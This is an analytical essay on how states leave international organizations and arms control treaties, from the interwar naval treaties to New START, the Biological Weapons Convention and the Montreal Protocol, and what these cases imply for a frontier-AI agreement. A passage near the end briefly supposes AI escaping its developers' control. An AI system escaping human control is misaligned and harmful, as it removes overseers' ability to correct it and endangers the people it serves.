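One departure can make another more likely even if another remains unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that one departure doubles the chance of another. An organization that had a 1.4 percent chance of losing a member in a given year would then have a 2.8 percent chance, and would very probably keep all its members. The 2026 brief also retains an important exception from the earlier work, that when an economically or politically powerful state leaves, others become more likely to follow.

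The main example is UNIDO. Britain left in 2012, and by 2017 eight more countries had left: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Britain and Denmark left even though they had supported UNIDO after the United States withdrew in the 1990s, when Britain stayed because of UNIDO's reforms and Denmark pledged extra money.

Even so, the cascade was slow, with eight departures over five years. That pace does not suggest that countries were racing to leave first, and they had little reason to, since leaving UNIDO early gave a country no lead over those that stayed. The followers may have been copying Britain or avoiding a larger share of the costs. They may also have shared Britain's complaints, in which case their departures were not contagion. Similarly, changes to whaling rules led several countries to threaten to leave the whaling commission in 1959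 and again in 1982, and some did leave, without needing another country's example.

The larger waves of exits came with political upheaval. Germany, Italy, Japan and several other countries left international bodies between 1935 and 1940, and Soviet-bloc states left a number of global organizations between 1949 and 1952. The League of Nations fell from 58 members at its height to 23 when it dissolved in 1946. In all these cases a wider conflict was already dividing the members, so it is hard to say how much the early exits contributed. This pattern is a concern for a body that would have to keep both the United States and China as members.

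In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 572 occasions between 1945 and 2010 on which one state left a multilateral treaty while others remained bound by it. Only 222 were the first such exit from that treaty, so about three in five followed an earlier one. Many of the later leavers probably had their own reasons, since a treaty with a hundred members can lose two of them decades apart.

An exit can also discourage others. Support for the European Union rose in other member states as voters watched Britain's long and difficult departure.

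### Sixty-six exits at once

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the bodies no longer served American interests. At the historical rate, all states combined would take more than 18 years to make 66 withdrawals.

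But most of the 66 would not count as withdrawals in the historical data. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organizations, and only a handful of those were on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN bodies were forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some UN bodies on the list have no member states and therefore no membership to give up, including the United Nations University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2026 brief. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that withdrawal from the UN bodies means ceasing to participate or pay. In the terms used here, that is closer to withholding money and attention than to exit.

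The announcement fits the usual pattern fairly well. One dissatisfied country is leaving many bodies at once, as Canada did on a much smaller scale after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. It kept its place where it has the most influence, including on the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, and at the World Bank, where it has the largest vote. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect that Washington may cancel some of the departures before they take effect, and that a later administration may reverse others. Fear that another country would leave first does not seem to have motivated departures such as the one from the Lead and Zinc Study Group.

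JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reported that the list also included the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The convention is a better comparison for AI because its members accept burdens to limit a shared danger, and the United States is one of the largest sources of that danger. If the departure of powerful members encourages others to leave, the effect should be easier to see there than in a commodity study group. The withdrawals may have little immediate effect, because the administration was already disengaging from at least some of the bodies, as Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) points out.

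### What leaving costs

To measure how much cooperation a country loses by leaving a treaty, Schmidt compared the treaty's other members with similar countries outside it, before and after the exit. Over the following seven years, the other members joined 7.9 percent fewer of the treaties to which the leaver belonged. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that is 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 expected. The countries outside the treaty also knew about the exit but didn't change their behaviour. The effect was larger when the leaver was a major power. After exits from security and economic treaties, it also spread to cooperation on other subjects.

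In 1966 France withdrew from the NATO agreement that governed allied forces on its soil. President Johnson told American officials to avoid recriminations, but when President de Gaulle said American troops must leave, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked him whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. NATO members joined fewer agreements with France until de Gaulle's death in 1970, and by 1972 they were joining them at the earlier rate again.

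*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds a wider loss of reputation. States that leave receive worse political risk ratings, lose some investor confidence and are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. This seems to conflict with Schmidt's finding that only the remaining members react, since analysts and investors are outsiders, though an investor's decision to lend money differs from a state's decision to sign a treaty. The material costs of leaving economic organizations were limited on average.

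None of this would do much to deter a government that thought it could win a decisive lead in AI. The United States and China already have permanent seats on the Security Council, and 29 missing ratifications are minor compared with such a lead. These consequences matter more to smaller members, and to a large member that cares little about leading in AI.

### Whether an exit clause keeps members in

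Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that the main purpose of a clause allowing members to leave is to persuade weak states to join. Suppose membership gives a group of weak states 5 units of benefit, and breaking the treaty to get out would do them 3 units of harm. A majority that can outvote them could adopt policies that do them up to 8 units of harm before they would leave, making them as much as 3 units worse off than if they had never joined. If they can leave freely, the limit falls to 5. A veto would protect them even better, so they need the exit clause most when they have no veto.

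The founding rules of 264 organizations fit this argument. Exit clauses appear in 41 percent of those that decide unanimously, 57 percent of those that decide by majority and 77 percent of those that give some members more votes than others. Exit clauses are therefore correlated with voting rules, but this does not show that any particular state would have stayed out without a clause.

In the model, a free right to leave causes departures only if members gain more by defecting than by staying. If the weak states in the example could gain 6 by defecting while the others remained bound, they would leave at once, and founders who foresaw this would not offer the right. The same problem would arise in AI if the first state to leave stood to gain a lot. Real founders seem less strict, since security organizations in the sample were more likely to have exit clauses than organizations in the comparison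 group.

Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses generally do not seem to make departures more common, but they think the European Union's exit clause, Article 50, probably made Britain's departure easier. They also expect exit clauses to become more dangerous if power shifts among the members after an organization is founded. An AI body might face such a shift within a year or two.

### Why security agreements may behave differently

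Most of the organizations in these datasets give no significant advantage to the member that leaves first. The datasets also define an organization as having at least three members, which excludes any agreement between the United States and China alone. The 2024 study left out two small organizations because a withdrawal from either practically amounted to its dissolution. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that broke up in 1979 after the Iranian revolution set off a series of withdrawals. Leaving it out was statistically sensible, but removed one of the cases most like a bank run in a security organization.

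The treaty data do not capture states that quietly stop complying and never file a notice of exit. Of the 244 security treaties in Schmidt's collection, only nine, or about 4 percent, lost a first member through a declared exit while others remained bound, compared with about 9 percent of all treaties. Security treaties may be more durable, or their members may prefer to cheat without leaving, and the data cannot show which. The 2024 survival analysis gives a reason to doubt that security treaties are more durable, because it found that security organizations had an estimated death rate about 1.75 times that of economic ones, although this estimate is only borderline significant.

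American decisions on arms control treaties can depend heavily on domestic politics. Between 1963 and 2021 the United States made 24 main decisions to accept, reject, extend or leave such a treaty, and in nine of them it stayed out or left. It refused to join the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, failed to ratify two treaties it had signed, and withdrew its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty. Only three of the nine were exits from treaties in force: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty.

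Republican presidents made all three exits. The last two, both under Trump, came when conservative treaty sceptics were also strong in the Senate. A Republican president alone doesn't guarantee an exit, since George W. Bush, who left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also concluded a new arms treaty with Russia in 2002. Under Democratic presidents, treaties failed when they seemed to bind the United States more tightly than its rivals. The 24 decisions leave out every year in which a president simply kept a treaty, so they are weak evidence of how often exits happen. On this evidence, though, a rival estimating *q*, the chance that the United States will defect first, should probably pay attention to American elections.

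The closest comparison to an AI agreement between great powers comes from European arms control. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) examines 22 agreements between rivals since the First World War that limited non-nuclear forces, and looks for combinations of conditions that go with success or failure. Agreements tended to fail when great-power rivalry was combined with either limits on each country's total forces or the lack of an outside body to help carry out the agreement. A Chinese-American limit on frontier AI would fit the first combination, and also the second unless both governments accepted outside inspectors.

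Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 possible combinations, so 22 cases leave very few for each. The proposed recipes for success also failed to hold up. But the explanation for failure is plausible. An agreement fixes a balance of forces at one moment, and the balance then changes. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the pact then dissolved and several of its members joined NATO. A party losing ground may abandon limits even when everyone is obeying them. This resembles the finding that declining states leave organizations, though here the motive is fear of a rival as well as a wish for better terms.

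Declining states may try to renegotiate first. Lippert (2024) argues in *How conventional arms control failures caused the Russo-Ukraine War* that Russia sought to revise or replace its agreements as the military balance moved towards NATO, and that its failure to do so contributed to its decision to invade Ukraine. The causal claim in the title is stronger than one case can prove, and Lippert elsewhere calls the invasion a war of choice.

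Renegotiation is hard partly because the stronger side seldom gives up much. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025, with Jordan Becker) examines 29 agreements and finds that only seven changed the existing military balance. It predicts that the stronger party will accept a relative loss when it feels safe in its region, thinks the balance is unstable and can no longer easily afford its superiority. The predictions failed in six cases, including three in which the stronger party made unexpected concessions, probably because it kept advantages in forces that the agreement didn't cover. A leader in AI might likewise accept a limit on training new models more readily if it could keep its advantage in chips.

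## Arms control treaties that members left

Most of the organizations in those datasets never limited weapons. A few arms control treaties did, and historians know a good deal about how they ended. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 are the best documented, and the records include telegrams in which diplomats guessed at what their rivals were building.

### Why the battleship race stopped

In 1921 three victors of the First World War were competing to build battleships. The US Congress had approved the largest naval programme in the country's history, Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain's admirals refused to come second to anyone. In *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, John Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College, attributes the halt to this race largely to cost. Japan's naval budget had grown more than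 fivefold in six years, to almost a third of national spending. In 1921 Japan's economy shrank by more than 8 percent and Britain's by 9.7 percent. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who had pushed the building programme through, said that he was at his wit's end.

In November 1921 the United States, the country that could best afford to keep building warships, proposed a halt. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships that each navy should stop building or scrap. President Harding had said privately that the United States would race if the others refused. Congress wanted to cut the building programme, but a foreign refusal would have helped Harding revive it, so Britain and Japan had reason to take the threat seriously.

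The treaty of February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. Japanese planners had wanted 70 percent of the American figure because they expected to fight one great battle in the western Pacific. Katō accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on fortifications at American and British bases in the region, because an American fleet would arrive there weakened without fortified bases. Hughes gave up little, since he doubted that Congress would pay for such bases. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed to him what Japan would settle for, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

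Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, counts 30 ships that the United States scrapped, 11 of them unfinished. But the treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and countries competed to build those instead. By January 1929 Japan had laid down or funded 125 naval vessels, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11. Walsh was a senator who wanted a bigger navy, and he counted a submarine the same as a cruiser, so his figures probably exaggerate how far the Americans had fallen behind, but the competition did shift to these ships. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that limits typically move competition into whatever they leave uncontrolled. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to the smaller warships.

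### Japan's discontent

Another admiral, Katō Kanji, never accepted the 60 percent. When Japan agreed to it, he swore that "war with America starts today", and he went on to lead an anti-treaty faction. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the faction's manoeuvres through Japanese naval records. In 1930 the faction demanded 70 percent in the smaller ships. Negotiators in London gave Japan 69.75 percent overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in a battle. To soften this, the Americans agreed to finish their heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have 72.2 percent of American strength in that class in 1935 and a declining share after that.

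Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who thought Japan could not win an arms race, needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Katō's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

The treaties were also becoming less favorable to Japan. While the United States built almost no warships, Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the treaty ratio provided. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Japanese naval policy rested on the premise that the Americans would never build up to treaty strength. But in 1933 President Roosevelt put $238 million of relief money into warships, and in 1934 Congress authorized the full treaty fleet. Much like the typical state that leaves an international organization, Japan disliked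 the rules and expected to be in a weaker position later. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, considers leaving rational for the navy, whose duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country. Fatton faults the political system for letting the navy impose its view on the government.

### Two years' notice

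The Washington treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and only if a member gave two years' notice. One member's notice would end it for all five on the same day, so the member that gave notice first got no legal head start. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Tokyo had asked all the powers to give notice together, but none agreed, so Japan was "constrained to act singly". He also denied any plan for a buildup. Two days earlier, Grew had guessed that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race". The army and navy already took about 47 percent of the budget, and the national debt nearly equaled a year's national income. Grew expected Tokyo to seek a compromise once it saw that the Americans really were building.

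In January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of a last naval conference in London after Britain and the United States refused a "common upper limit", meaning equal navies. By then the main reason for stopping the naval race in 1921 had gone. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting arms budgets would restore prosperity. But by the mid-1930s, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, deficit spending, even on warships, was reviving growth, and fastest in Japan, which made racing politically easier. In February 1936 mutinous soldiers killed Takahashi Korekiyo, the Japanese finance minister who still resisted the admirals.

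### Escalating on a suspicion

Britain, the United States and France signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It dropped the ratios and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. If a country outside the treaty exceeded these limits, an escalator clause let a member exceed them too without leaving, after warning the others and waiting three months. Time reported that Britain had already used a similar clause in the 1930 treaty to respond to German shipbuilding.

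The clause also made the treaty depend on Japan, which was outside it. Japan would not accept the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches in 1937. Papers published by the U.S. State Department show that the British planned to ask Tokyo to do nothing that would trigger the clause and "so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan what warships it was building. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had refused to answer (Hansard, 1938). On 8 March the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that he had "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limits. Hull wanted to escalate anyway, because Japan's silence affected American security.

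The French were unhappy. They could not establish that Japan was building such ships, and very large battleships would have been a heavy burden for them. In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Johnson passed on their request that the allies consider how "the first departure" would affect the countries still observing the treaty. The press report *Navy Strength* says that in April France decided to stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that. The agreed limit then rose to 45,000 tons after what the naval history site Navy General Board calls "diplomatic gyrations".

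The suspicion was correct. Japan had started building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, and Japan hid it so well that the Americans did not learn its true size until well into the war. In the same press report, the Japanese navy defended its silence by saying that a weaker navy cannot do without secrecy. The argument was self-serving but had some merit, since a richer rival that knows exactly what it faces can build something better. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the general problem. A side that is open enough to prove its compliance may weaken itself so much that the other side reneges to exploit it.

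### What Japan gained

The *Yamato* and its sister ship were the most powerful battleships in the world when they joined the fleet. American yards did not start a 45,000-ton battleship until June 1940, so Japan had a lead of about two and a half years. A month later the U.S. Congress' *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940) authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships, including 385,000 tons of capital ships. That was more than the 315,000 tons of capital ships that the Washington treaty had allowed Japan in total. The United States could outbuild Japan, and by leaving, Japan had given up its guarantee of three-fifths of American strength.

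The freeze on Pacific fortifications lapsed too, but Congress was slow to fund new ones, as Hughes had expected. In February 1939 the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 to strike out $5 million for harbour works on Guam, even though the navy had promised that it wasn't planning a fortress.

Britain entered the race quickly. It laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could, so it had clearly used the notice period to prepare. The United States did not authorize a fleet larger than the treaties allowed until May 1938, when it approved an increase that Walsh puts at about 23 percent.

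### Did Japan leave a sinking institution or sink it?

By late 1934 few people expected the Washington treaty to last. Time wrote that "all the world had long expected" Japan's notice. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) reported French officials as saying that France had never been enthusiastic about the treaty and would never have denounced it, but now that somebody else had, "so much the better". American and British leaders had fallback plans and did not stake their prestige on the last conference. In an Oxford thesis, Hall (1982) finds that the system was vulnerable because it covered too few countries and too few kinds of weapon.

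But people expected Japan to leave. There is little sign that Japan feared Britain or America would leave first, and its failed proposal for a joint notice is good evidence that neither planned to, since one of them would probably have accepted if it had wanted a way out. Japan therefore ended a treaty that its main rivals would have kept. According to Grew, it had hoped that the Americans would go on building less than the treaty allowed.

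The treaty of 1936 is a better example of a weakening institution. Its members wanted limits, but they raised them step by step because they couldn't see what an outsider was building. Meanwhile, France worried about the effects of the first departure.

### Leaving a rival that complied, and one that cheated

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, because a country with strong defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, citing the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and missiles by terrorists and by states other than Russia. It did not accuse Russia of cheating. Like most arms control treaties, the ABM Treaty let a member leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and such a clause rules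 out very few withdrawals because the member itself makes that judgement.

Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty freed the United States to build missile defences, but it built them slowly, placing its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and reaching 44 by 2017. Russia had thousands of warheads and did not need to respond quickly. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a warhead treaty that had never entered into force, but the two presidents had signed another warhead treaty three weeks earlier. At first, leaving seemed to have done the United States little harm. Then in 2018 President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and called them an answer to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway, but a country judging the withdrawal by its first few years would have missed this possible consequence.

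The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the American account, Russia began testing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia denied it. After years of trying to bring Russia back into compliance, the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025). China had never been a member and had many missiles of this kind, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

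Russia secretly violated the INF Treaty before the United States left it, and Russia gained from the violation, as Aarne and Petrie's condition would predict. It had several battalions of the banned missile before the Americans had any equivalent, which was a useful but hardly decisive advantage. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days after leaving, and in 2024 it sent launchers to the Philippines. That year Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such weapons first.

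The treaty ended even though the violation had been known about for five years. In most of the models, a member responds as soon as it detects a defection, but an accuser may need time to protect its intelligence sources, persuade its allies and decide whether a flawed treaty is still better than none.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 it "suspended" its participation, which the treaty did not provide for, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Russia thus remained in the treaty while openly breaching its inspection rules. The United States responded by withholding its own data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that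 Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it could not confirm this without inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either the United States or Russia withdrawing, because its terms allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021. Both governments had known the expiry date for five years, but neither is known to have gone far over the treaty's limits before then. Neither had much to gain from doing so, since each could already destroy the other.

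Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in force, while Washington said it wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant reported that no talks were under way and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

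On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads and the other two countries' at more than 5,000 each. A treaty that froze those numbers would leave China with about an eighth of each rival's stockpile. Japan resented being limited to three-fifths under the 1922 naval treaty. Maurer argued in The National Interest that China seems to want parity, and that the 1930s are therefore a better guide to its behaviour than the 1922 treaty.

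### An exit that started no run

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five of its members have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, but it suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003, after the United States had accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea revived the notice and claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

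North Korea is the only member to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear from its weapons, had an American promise of protection, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That made it far less dangerous to let North Korea arm first. They also had less to lose by waiting than depositors in a bank run do. Both have advanced nuclear industries, and a bomb program started in 2005 would have deterred North Korea about as well as one started in 2003. Leaving would also have put at risk the supply of imported fuel on which their reactors depended.

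The other members learned little about one another from North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea had been under suspicion for a decade, and its departure did not suggest that Brazil or Sweden was about to follow. In Granovetter's terms, most members had thresholds far above one, meaning that they would leave only after many others had.

American protection is probably the most important of these reasons for the countries nearest to North Korea. If so, the treaty's stability there depends partly on their alliances with the United States, and doubts about those alliances could weaken the treaty more than another North Korean nuclear test. In polls, about 70 percent of South Koreans say they want their country to have nuclear weapons, but their government has stayed in the treaty.

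### Five notices in eight weeks

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. All five gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, and each exit took effect six months after notice.

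The five countries that left the mine ban had no reason to fear one another, although their withdrawals look like a run. Estonian mines do not threaten Finland, and no country gained an advantage over the others by filing first. All five border Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on a huge scale. Copying also explains little about the withdrawals, because the first four countries coordinated openly and Finland had been reviewing the ban since late 2024, before the four ministers spoke.

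A common threat is therefore the better explanation, though it doesn't account for everything, since Norway also borders Russia, in the far north, and stayed in. The countries probably also influenced when each other left, because five countries leaving a humanitarian treaty can share the criticism that one would face alone. This is a mild form of contagion, in which each departure reduces the criticism for the next country to leave but doesn't make it more dangerous to stay.

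Ukraine was in a harder position because the treaty doesn't let a country leave in the middle of a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, which suggests that a member under enough pressure may find another way out when a treaty blocks withdrawal. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and neither did New START when Russia suspended its participation.

### How much time the others had

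Two years' notice is long only if a rival cannot do much harm in that time. The table compares the notice each treaty required with the time a member took to produce a new weapon after leaving.

| Treaty | Notice required | How soon others learned of the first defection | From exit to the first new weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 2 years | At once | 5 years, until the *Yamato* entered service |
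| ABM | 6 months | At once | 2 years |
| INF | 6 months | 5 years or more | None for Russia, about 4 years for the United States |
| Non-Proliferation | 3 months (North Korea claimed to owe 1 day) | Probably several years | Nearly 4 years, until North Korea's first test |

When a member left openly and the weapon was slow to build, the others had years to respond, and leaving first gained little. In the two cases where detection took a long time, a member had violated the treaty secretly. The notice period hardly mattered in either case, because the violator had done much of its work before anyone gave notice. Ottawa's notice period had little to do with rivalry between members, because the feared opponent had never joined the treaty. New START ended on a fixed date that favoured neither side.

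Leaving first did not bring a decisive lead in any of these cases, which may be partly why the treaties lasted as long as they did. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how governments behave when leaving second could be fatal.

### From battleships to training runs

Observers near a shipyard could count battleships, and missile silos can be counted in satellite images. AI chips and data centres are physical too, so a limit on them would resemble a limit on warship tonnage. But the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a prohibited model the next, and may look no different from outside. A finished model fits on a few disks. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, which is much harder than counting them.

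Inspectors might also learn too much. A photograph of the *Yamato* would have shown the Americans what they had to build against, but they would still have needed years to build it. An inspector who learns how a rival trains its models could take home a method that speeds up development within weeks. A developer that is behind may refuse inspection for the reason Japan gave in 1938, and the leader may refuse because inspection could reveal the methods that keep it ahead.

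Paused AI work is also easier to restart. The ships that the United States scrapped after 1922 would have taken years to replace, but a company can resume a halted training run the same day. AI may also move too fast for the usual notice periods. If catch-up times are as short as those in Gan's example, a six-month notice period could last as long as the whole race.

Other features carry over better. Limits on the size of training runs would push developers towards better algorithms, much as limits on battleships pushed navies towards cruisers. An agreement that left out a strong competitor would have the same weakness as the 1936 treaty, whose members raised their limits because of what Japan might be doing. An escalator clause would still be worth having in an AI agreement, since it lets a member respond without leaving, but someone would need to decide what counts as evidence before any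 suspicion arises. Otherwise a rival's refusal to answer could be enough to trigger the clause. Domestic politics would also matter. Katō Kanji's faction lost the argument in 1930 but prevailed within five years, even though the treaty's text had not changed.

A battleship threatens the enemy, but AI that escaped its developers' control could also threaten the state that built it. If such an escape were possible, that state would have a reason to hold back that no admiral had in 1934, even if its rival had left the treaty. But this would restrain only a government that believed in the danger, and a leader who opposed limits on AI as Katō Kanji opposed limits on navies probably wouldn't believe in it.

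## Technology agreements that were broken in secret, held, or never began

Russia broke the INF Treaty for years before the United States left it. The Soviet Union had earlier broken the Biological Weapons Convention on a much larger scale, and neither it nor Russia ever left that treaty. The convention has a perfect record in the exit statistics because no party has ever used its withdrawal clause (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

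### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lack of inspection seemed tolerable because the United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and many Western officials thought such weapons had little military use.

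In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention and a year before it took effect, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five large military research institutes, three pilot plants and five factories that could make civilian products or weapons. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. One institute, at Obolensk near Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall.

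In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat biologist, defected to Britain, and Western governments only then learned that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than they had thought. Biopreparat's first deputy director, Ken Alibek, confirmed this after moving to the United States in 1992, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme that year. The detection lag was about 15 years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a formal verification protocol allowed non-compliance.

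Leaving openly would have gained the Soviet Union very little, because it would have had to give three months' notice and the United States could have restarted its own programme. By remaining a member, the Soviet Union could arm itself while the United States stayed disarmed.

It is harder to see what the Soviet Union gained from the arsenal. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Fear may have been part of the motive. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. As a defector, he had reasons to please his hosts. But if his account is accurate, the lack of inspectors helped the Soviet Union hide its cheating and also left the United States unable to prove that it was complying.

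In most of the models, discovering a violation ends the agreement. In this case, the United States and Britain complained privately, and in 1992 Russia agreed to let their experts visit suspect sites. The visits stopped within a few years and never reached the military laboratories. Nobody left the convention or openly restarted a programme, presumably because the accusers had not wanted germ weapons anyway. Finke notes that the United States was still making accusations in 2025.

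The Soviet programme was a very strong argument for inspection, and the members spent years negotiating a protocol to add it. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that it would not catch cheats but would expose companies' secrets and defensive research. Both objections had some merit. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, so a visit brief enough to suit the companies might miss a violation, and a thorough one might reveal their methods. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry and therefore the most commercial secrets to lose. Because a country may refuse inspection to protect such secrets, refusal is weak evidence of cheating. The talks also suggest that inspection is hard to add later, since by 2001 every member already had the treaty's benefits without admitting inspectors.

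### How joining the ozone treaty became the cheaper choice

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, when the science was only just settling. According to IDOS's *World Ozone Day*, even the link between some of the chemicals and ozone loss had been in doubt. The protocol now has 197 members, including every country that ever made significant amounts of these chemicals, and Jehn (2026) puts the reduction in the chemicals at almost 100 percent.

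A country that cuts its CFCs pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs in several steps.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to cut its consumption alone.

Members then stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could avoid these limits by showing that it met the same targets. The limits also protected members' industries, because a company could not avoid the rules by moving its factory abroad and exporting back.

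The trade limits mattered more as membership grew. Suppose that replacing CFCs costs a country 4, that its own cuts bring it a benefit of 1, and that losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 10. Without trade limits, it saves 3 by staying out, whatever the others do. With them, it does better to join once members account for more than 30 percent of that trade. The limits thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each country does better to join if enough others do, and the rule on ratification helps membership start above the threshold.

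Payments lowered the threshold for poorer countries. The protocol gave these countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover their switching costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, a payment of 2 lowers the threshold from 30 percent to 10 percent.

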